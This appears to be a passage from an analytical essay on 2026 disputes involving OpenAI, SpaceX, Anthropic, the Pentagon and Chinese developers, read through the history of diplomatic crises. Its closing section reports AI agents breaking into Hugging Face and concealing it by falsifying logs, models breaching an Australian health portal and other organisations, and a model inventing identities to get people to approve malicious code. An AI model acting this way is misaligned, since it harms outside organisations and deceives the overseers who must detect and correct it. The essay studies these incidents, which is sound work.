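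Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI called the decision disappointing, according to The American Bazaar, and said its own models remained available to Anthropic. It did not withdraw them in response, which avoided the alternating retaliation seen in the tit-for-tat models. Later that month the two companies published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models, the kind of work that Anthropic's exception allowed.

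### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He started xAI in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission for profit. OpenAI replied that Musk had once wanted a for-profit company under his own control and was now trying to hold back a competitor.

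In January 2025, while the case was pending, Musk's lawyer asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, to open its assets to bidders. In February Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman refused, and in April OpenAI countersued, calling the offer a sham meant to disrupt its business.

By the trial, Musk was seeking $150 billion. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had sued too late, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). He has said he will appeal, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* notes.

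Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was not a minor dispute, because it concerned the control and structure of one of the world's most valuable private companies. But it shows a limit on how far a court can resolve a dispute between rivals. The ruling that Musk sued too late did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so neither side had much reason to change its mind about the other. The trial also gave OpenAI a new complaint, because Musk admitted under oath that xAI had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, which OpenAI's terms prohibited.

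### Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026. In late April SpaceX tentatively agreed to acquire Cursor, another programming tool that offered models from several developers, according to Fortune (2026). The $60 billion purchase closed on 14 August.

On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owned both companies. OpenAI also said it would supply no future models to Cursor and that it had to answer for how customers used Astra, its next model. It had reason to be cautious, because a month earlier it had learned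 that its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, which quotes both men, adds that Musk had imposed a similar cut-off on OpenAI in December 2022, when he stopped its access to Twitter's data.

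Some reports made OpenAI's position sound firmer than it was. The Free Press Journal wrote that Astra would not be available to Cursor "under any circumstance". OpenAI had said only that it was not providing future models, which left it more room to change course. Programmers could also still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date. On 2 December, the companies announced an agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and added Astra to it. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both teams (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

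The contract helps explain why OpenAI announced a break before the two sides had finished talking. OpenAI could cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. If it had let that period pass, it would have lost that option and had to rely on promises from an owner it distrusted. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, which kept its right to leave and gave it time to negotiate.

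Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI gains 10 from supplying Cursor if SpaceX keeps to the terms, loses 30 if SpaceX breaks them, and gains nothing by ending the contract. Supplying Cursor is better only if the chance of a breach is below 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, OpenAI should end the contract, even though SpaceX would probably comply. If better safeguards lower the chance to 10 per cent, supplying Cursor brings an expected gain of 6. OpenAI could therefore have been sincere both when it gave notice in August and when it signed a new agreement in December.

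OpenAI publicly missed its own deadline and suffered no obvious penalty. The programmers who used its models in Cursor wanted it to back down, and the new safeguards gave it a reason to. SpaceX did not boast of victory, and its announcement said it was committed to supporting a variety of models from other companies.

### Was the Cursor cut-off a pretext?

OpenAI had a commercial reason to leave Cursor, because it sells Codex, a competing programming tool. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argued that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. On this view, Musk's broken contracts were an excuse for withdrawing. The tests applied earlier to governments give mixed results here.

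| Test | Evidence from the Cursor dispute | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preparation | OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, and no plan to stop before the SpaceX deal has come to light | Weak evidence against a pretext |
| Effect of offering redress | OpenAI stayed after SpaceX accepted stronger protections | Evidence against a pretext, unless other terms mattered more |
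| Change of reasons | OpenAI cited distrust in August and better safeguards in December | The two reasons are consistent |
| Action compared with grievance | OpenAI moved to end Cursor's contract over breaches by Twitter and xAI | Unclear, because all three now had the same owner |

The exception for programmers who paid OpenAI directly is slight evidence of a pretext. Those programmers would still have received OpenAI's answers inside software that SpaceX owned, so the cut-off would not have removed every opportunity to copy the answers. But it would have ended OpenAI's contract with SpaceX and made each programmer responsible for following the terms.

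The agreement is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's complaint was real, but its terms are not public. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI never explained its change of mind, and repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, or that SpaceX may have hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The talk of trust was probably at least partly a pretext if the agreement mainly changed who paid whom, but probably sincere if it limited what SpaceX could store and gave OpenAI a way to check. The agreement may have done both.

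Anthropic faced the same new owner and made the opposite choice. The Free Press Journal reported that it promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI exaggerated the danger, because Anthropic needed SpaceX's data centres and did not have OpenAI's history with Musk.

### Chinese developers and distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it learns to imitate the other's abilities. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

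In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones and that DeepSeek said had cost far less to train. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. That September, in material published with a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Training on those pages could make a model resemble OpenAI's even if no one at DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's terms, so resemblance alone cannot prove the charge.

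Account records are better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. Outsiders could not check how Anthropic had linked the accounts to the three companies. Anthropic also used the accusation to argue for tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China, which it already supported. By the earlier tests, this is a reason to suspect that the complaint served a larger aim, but it is not evidence against the copying itself.

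Within days of R1's release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence of distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI took its complaint to the House of Representatives committee on China. The matter became a dispute between governments that April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

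Musk testified that xAI had done to OpenAI much the same thing that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. OpenAI used his admission as a reason to cancel a contract, and the two sides replaced the contract within about three months. OpenAI had no comparable contract to renegotiate with DeepSeek, and an American judgment would have been hard to enforce in China. The two disputes therefore differed mainly in what OpenAI could do about the copying. With no effective way to use the courts against DeepSeek, OpenAI turned to its government, and that dispute became part of a much larger rivalry.

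### Do disputes between developers keep escalating?

These disputes suggest a scale of escalation from public criticism to loss of access, then a lawsuit, then an appeal to a government, though none of them followed it one step at a time.

| Dispute | Steps taken, in order | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Loss of access, then criticism | Windsurf regained access in 2025 under a new owner |
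| OpenAI's use of Claude | Loss of access and criticism together | No known escalation after August 2025 |
| Musk and OpenAI | Loss of Twitter data, criticism, lawsuit, appeal to state officials | Musk lost at trial and plans to appeal |
| Cursor | Notice of a cut-off and criticism together | OpenAI and SpaceX have a new agreement |
| Distillation | Public accusation, then appeals to the US government | Unresolved |

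None of the three disputes over access to models is known to have led to a lawsuit. One reason is that suppliers had often reserved the right to end or restrict service, so customers had little to sue over. Customers could also turn to other models, and suppliers lost revenue for as long as a cut-off lasted. In the bargaining model's terms, the stakes were small compared with the losses from a complete break, which left plenty of room for a settlement.

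The two disputes that went further differed from these in the size of the stakes and in what the courts could do. Musk wanted to change who controlled OpenAI, which a supply contract could not do. American developers wanted to stop copying by companies that American courts had little power over.

Five disputes are far too few to estimate a rate of escalation, and because all five became news, the share of disputes that stop early is probably higher than the table suggests. But the disputes were linked. OpenAI's case against SpaceX in August 2026 rested on a contract that Twitter had broken years earlier and on testimony from a trial that had ended in May. A settlement over Cursor does not remove those grievances, and either company could cite them again in the next dispute.

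A government can also enter a dispute without a competitor asking it to, and a competitor may still gain. In early 2026, OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over how the military could use Claude.

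## 2026: Anthropic against the US government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, like OpenAI's with SpaceX, began over what a customer could do with an AI model. Unlike an ordinary customer, the Pentagon could declare its supplier a danger to national security, and it did so in March 2026. In June, in a separate dispute, the government issued an export directive against a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. It reversed that directive after 18 days, while the Pentagon dispute was still in court in November.

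### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

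In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. After that, he could not make an exception for Anthropic without departing from his own order.

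Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to stay within the law did not reassure him. Pentagon officials replied that a supplier should not hold a veto over military decisions. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing about uses that neither had planned, and about who would decide if that changed.

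Even an attempt at flexibility led to disagreement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. In the order, Lin treats this as an offer to permit exceptions, while Michael described it as a demand for an approval role in operational decisions.

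### A question about a military operation

An Anthropic executive later asked a software supplier about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the January raid on the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere with future operations. Michael wrote that, while American forces were in action, the company had challenged a use its terms clearly permitted.

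The executive may have been worried about the law, ethics or whether Claude could do the job. In her order, Lin found nothing in the government's records to show which. She also recorded as undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that operation.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard Anthropic's other lawsuit, described what seems to be the same episode differently. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the court cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation, and said this had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, goes further, saying Anthropic had asserted that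 a potential operation would violate its terms. Either way, a remark to a third company had become evidence about how Anthropic would behave in a war.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had other suppliers who did not raise them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

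These threats seem to contradict each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They make sense if Hegseth mainly wanted control, since he could get it either by using Claude on his own terms or by removing it. They are much harder to explain if he feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, because compelling a saboteur to supply the armed forces would increase the danger.

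| Date | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand | |
| 27 February | President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announced the supply chain label | Amodei criticised the Pentagon and OpenAI in a memo to his staff |
| 2 March | The Treasury secretary said his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products | Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk |
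| 3 March | | Hegseth signed the formal determination |
| 4 March | A news site published Amodei's memo to staff | Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here"; Anthropic received the formal notice |

Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, though Amodei had already refused in public. Hegseth's statement went beyond the label and prohibited anyone who did business with the military from having "any commercial activity with Anthropic". It ended with "This decision is final." The government later conceded in court that no law allowed him to impose that wider boycott.

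### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). In his memo that day, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He may have been right, but he was describing a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion.

The OpenAI contract gave the Pentagon less to lose from a break with Anthropic. That narrowed the range of deals both sides would accept and made Hegseth's threat easier to believe and to carry out. The contract does not show that OpenAI wanted Anthropic banned. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

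### Two courts

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one of the laws. On 8 April, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against a court's interference in military supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June.

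On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two to one.

| Question | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and a designation under a 2010 law | A designation under a 2018 law |
| Does a supply chain risk require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the evidence support the Pentagon's fear? | No | Yes; it had "ample support" |
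| Was the government punishing speech? | Yes | No; Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No; it should have had one beforehand | Yes; prompt notice and a later chance were enough |

Lin wrote that the Pentagon's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of Anthropic's technology. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. According to evidence the government did not dispute, Anthropic could do neither. It delivers a fixed copy of the model, which runs on systems the company cannot enter, and it cannot see what the military asks Claude. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they replace the old one.

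The government then dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide an unwanted restriction in a future model. This danger also persuaded the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic admitted that it trained Claude to refuse some tasks, and the court noted that Claude had already refused requests from government users. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a defence system relying on Claude might therefore "fail to engage" when needed, as MeriTalk reports.

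Both technical claims can be true, because Anthropic can be unable to alter a model the Pentagon already has and still be able to shape the next one. The important question is then whether the Pentagon's tests would find a hidden restriction. The government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that officials cannot check them as they would check hardware, according to Fortune. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

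That argument applies to every AI developer, and according to Lin's order, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models. The majority answered that Anthropic had shown it was willing to enforce its restrictions through training. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. One of the incidents the government relied on involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version made for national security agencies. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

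### Why both rulings can stand

The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, secretly add harmful functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin concluded that it covers hidden attacks, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them. The 2018 law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to Anthropic's later petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean merely arranging or controlling something. On that reading, an honest supplier can still be a risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

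The difference between the laws does not explain why the appeals court and Lin disagreed about free speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government had done something likely to deter such speech, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. According to Steptoe, the appeals court accepted that Anthropic had spoken out and that the Pentagon had acted against it, but found no link between the two. Lin found one in the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written in a memo that the company's risk level rose as it became more hostile in the press.

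The courts therefore gave different accounts of why the same officials acted in the same week. Both judgments can take effect because they concern different orders, and neither court has to follow the other. Lin also had to explain why the ban covered the Treasury, which a desire to keep Claude out of weapons systems could not account for. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from Pentagon work, which fits a contract dispute much better.

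Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's reading gives the Pentagon considerable power over its suppliers, because most software makers decide what their products will refuse to do. The court still required the Pentagon to have reasonable grounds for concern, but said unclear cases should be decided in the government's favour.

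The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic's other business. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Claude from civilian agencies. According to Steptoe, by 19 October the Pentagon had still not published the formal exclusion order it needed to apply the ban widely.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports its argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one "that presumptively reaches every government contractor". On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026)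 predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision by that date.

### Why the Pentagon dispute escalated

On the undisputed evidence, Michael was wrong to believe that Anthropic could switch Claude off. By Levy's test, this misperception caused the rupture only if Hegseth would have decided differently with a correct belief. The two courts disagreed about whether he would have. According to The Vanguard USA, the D.C. Circuit majority excused the lack of a prior hearing because a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Lin refused to assume that and thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more.

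Later events give the majority some support. In late March the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, yet it reaffirmed the designation in June. But Hegseth had much more to lose by reversing a public decision in June than by making a different one in February. For the same reason, Madison's refusal of a truce in August 1812 was weak evidence about what he would have done in May.

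The wide ban fits the tests for a pretext better than the exclusion from Pentagon systems does. Lin's order found no documented concern about supply chain risk before the dispute became public. Michael finished his memo one working day after Hegseth announced its conclusion, and the government changed its reasons during the lawsuit. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have been enough if officials only wanted a supplier with no restrictions.

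The government's best reply to the charge of retaliation is that Michael kept negotiating after Anthropic had publicly criticised the Pentagon, which it argued an official who wanted revenge would not have done. Lin saw two separate efforts, with Michael seeking a contract while Hegseth and Trump publicly punished Anthropic. The designation may also have been a bargaining threat that Hegseth had to carry out once Amodei refused, as in the brinkmanship crises Lebow describes. That would explain why Michael still wanted a deal on 4 March, but it would not make the fear of sabotage more convincing, because a company that might poison its model would still be dangerous after signing a contract.

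Late messages explain very little of this dispute. Amodei and Michael had exchanged emails since December, and Amodei's assurance about the operation arrived before Hegseth acted. Anthropic learned the detailed case against it only after suing, although Michael, who wrote that case, was emailing Amodei draft contracts at the time. Communication failed because the Pentagon never asked Anthropic whether it was able to shut Claude down, which Michael could have done in any of those emails.

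Of the four routes, the difficulty of backing down fits the timing best. Hegseth privately called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and Michael thought a contract was close. But Hegseth had publicly set a deadline and threatened to punish Anthropic for missing it, and Amodei had publicly refused on grounds of conscience, so either man would have looked weak if he had given way. Michael may have exaggerated how close they were to agreement, as negotiators often do to get a signature. The publication of Amodei's memo, which accused the Pentagon of lying, probably made signing harder too.

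### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government issued an export directive against the model after a report that someone had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding. The government reversed the directive on 30 June, with commitments that each side could present as a gain.

It is harder to judge whether misperception caused this dispute, because a report of a bypass supports several conclusions. It suggests that the safeguards failed at least once, but does not establish how harmful the model's answers were, whether other people could repeat the bypass, or whether competing models had the same weakness. Officials who feared the worst could have been reasoning sensibly from incomplete evidence. Anthropic also had a reason to use the word "misunderstanding", which implies that the government had its facts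 wrong rather than that the safeguards were poor. The reversal is consistent with Anthropic's account, but also with the possibility that the problem was real and the undertakings reduced it.

The word saved face in much the same way as Prince Albert's suggestion that Captain Wilkes had acted without instructions. It implied no bad faith on anyone's part, so officials could withdraw the directive without admitting that it had been unfair, and they could cite the undertakings as a new fact. Anthropic could say its model was available again, and the government could say its intervention had produced results.

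Anthropic had some reason to suspect a pretext, because the Pentagon had reaffirmed the supply chain label only nine days before the directive. But the government accepted a remedy, which counts against that suspicion. On the invented figures used earlier for offers of redress, an observer who started at even odds should now put the chance of a pretext at 10 per cent. That chance would be higher if the undertakings had little to do with the bypass.

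Speed mattered more in this dispute than in the Pentagon one. If the bypass was serious, each day of access could add to the harm, so officials had reason to act before they finished checking. Anthropic could lose business while they checked, but an order that lasted 18 days did much less damage than a permanent one would have.

The two complaints also differed in what Anthropic could offer to resolve them. A developer can repair a weak safeguard, and others can test it. By the summer, the Pentagon mainly complained that it could not trust Anthropic. The company could not easily disprove that, especially when the Pentagon treated public criticism as a reason for distrust.

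### Mixed signals in September

In early September the Commerce Secretary said that he trusted Anthropic, while a Pentagon official said that the supply chain designation still stood. The official was legally correct, because one of the two designations remained in force while the D.C. Circuit considered it. Lin had struck down the other a few days earlier.

A company can overestimate how united a government is, just as rival governments do. If Anthropic had taken the Commerce Secretary's remark as a sign that the Pentagon was about to relent, the ruling of 25 September would have surprised it. If it had taken the Pentagon's statement as the view of the whole government, it might have missed chances to cooperate elsewhere. In April, for example, Anthropic and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity, and Lin's order cites news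 reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

The Commerce Secretary could not promise anything on Hegseth's behalf, so his trust was a weak signal about military contracts. Thailand's prime minister had a similar problem with her army in 2025. The September statements contradicted each other less than they seemed to, because Commerce and the Pentagon have different powers and were handling different complaints.

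### Was the issue minor?

Control over how the armed forces use AI is not obviously minor, and both sides called it vital. AFPI, a think tank that supports the administration's position, says a company cannot build its product into military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the country fights. Anthropic said that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If Claude misidentified a target or helped to watch millions of people, the harm could far exceed the value of any contract.

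A small concession can also do a lot of harm if it sets a precedent. Suppose, with invented figures, that accepting Anthropic's two limits would do the Pentagon 2 units of harm and losing Claude would do it 10. Taken alone, the limits are worth accepting. But if four other suppliers then demanded limits that did 3 units of harm each, the total would be 14, and the Pentagon would do better to lose Claude. Anthropic had to consider its reputation too. If it had given up the limits under a three-day ultimatum, other customers would have had reason to think its remaining rules were negotiable.

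The refusal was a costly signal that Anthropic meant what it said. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. The government disputed the damage, pointing to Anthropic's growth in the spring, but by then Lin's temporary order had blocked most of the measures. Michael thought Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity. If the refusal won Anthropic customers, it cost less than the company estimated and was weaker evidence of conviction.

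The Pentagon dispute does not clearly count as minor under the definition used for states. Hegseth had other suppliers, so he lost relatively little by breaking with Anthropic, and he may well have valued the principle more. Anthropic risked much more but still refused, which suggests that it valued the limits highly or expected the courts to protect it. The question about the January operation was certainly minor, since Amodei had already said that he did not object. The Fable 5 dispute is closer to the definition, if the bypass was not very dangerous.

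The importance of the principle helps explain why neither side gave way, but it explains less well what the government did next. Hegseth could have kept full control over military decisions by ending Anthropic's contract and using ordinary procurement rules to keep Claude out of sensitive systems. AFPI's argument would justify those steps, but it does not explain why a contractor should have had to stop using Claude for non-military work, unless the purpose was to warn other companies. A warning can be a rational way to protect a valuable precedent, like the reputation for firmness in the worked example. The government's action also turned a disagreement about two uses that the Pentagon said it did not plan into a threat to much of Anthropic's business.

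## 2026: intrusions by AI agents and late warnings

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly change how its model behaved. AI developers disclosed a different problem in the summer of 2026, when they reported that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, and that nobody at the companies had ordered it. The models were working as AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, running programs and using the internet.

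Governments have often had to answer for distant officers who acted without orders, such as Captain Wilkes in 1861. But Wilkes reported what he had done as soon as he reached port, whereas a developer may not learn for weeks that its agent has done anything wrong.

### How long the news took

Between 11 and 13 July, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA, an American broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise was scored.

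An earlier intrusion, on 18 June, came to light later. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, some dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

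| Incident | Intrusion | When the developer knew | First notice | Time from intrusion to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 16 July, from Hugging Face itself | 3 to 5 days |
| Australian health statistics | 18 June | August | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government | 84 days |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, in public | Up to about four months |

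Australia waited 84 days for news of the intrusion, longer than the 78 days that a question from London and an answer from Washington would have taken in 1812. The cause was different, because OpenAI could have sent a message to Canberra in seconds. OpenAI found out about the intrusion in August, so it was unaware of it for 44 to 74 days and took the remaining 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

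A faster channel or a stricter duty to report can shorten only the second period. Shortening the first, which was longer in the Australian case, requires better monitoring of agents. India's silence after it fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake in 2022 was a simpler failure, because its officers knew almost at once that they had lost control of a weapon.

OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source of the Hugging Face break-in until four days after Hugging Face announced it. Until then, OpenAI could neither apologise nor explain.

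### Why nobody struck back

Hugging Face made the attack public, and the Australian government later announced the breach of its portal. Neither is known to have broken into OpenAI's systems in return. American law generally forbids companies from doing that, and Hugging Face could sue or complain to the authorities instead. The Australian government had the means to retaliate but little reason to. OpenAI had admitted the intrusion, had reported no loss of patient records, and is based in an allied country. The intrusion was also over by the time Australia learned of it, nearly three months later.

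These incidents are therefore a poor guide to what would happen between hostile governments. If a Chinese ministry had found several hundred American AI agents in its network, working together and deleting the evidence, its officials would have had good reason to suspect a foreign intelligence service. Coordination and concealment have usually been good indices of a planned operation, in Jervis's sense of evidence that is hard to fake. But the agents at Hugging Face showed both, although no person had planned the attack.

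An American denial might not help much, because a government that had ordered the intrusion could also blame a runaway agent. A denial would be more convincing if it came before the victim discovered the intrusion, because a government would not want to reveal its own secret operation. This is the best argument for giving notice quickly, even when the first message contains little information.

### The US-China incident channel

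The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings in September 2026, when Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. Their negotiators had already discussed AI during trade consultations that month, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Each government published its own text of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews.com quotes both.

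| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference may be only stylistic, but it could matter if officials had to decide whether a fault in an ordinary model was serious enough to report, because "super intelligence" can also mean a system far more capable than people. No agent in the 2026 incidents met that description.

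The bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion into the Australian portal would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

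A low threshold would produce many warnings about trivial events, and officials might stop reading them carefully. A high one would leave out the intrusions most likely to look like spying, because an agent can enter a sensitive network without damaging anything. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea avoided part of this problem by listing dangerous acts, such as mock attacks, instead of asking officers to judge how much harm each act did. A similar list for AI agents might include entering a government network or altering its records.

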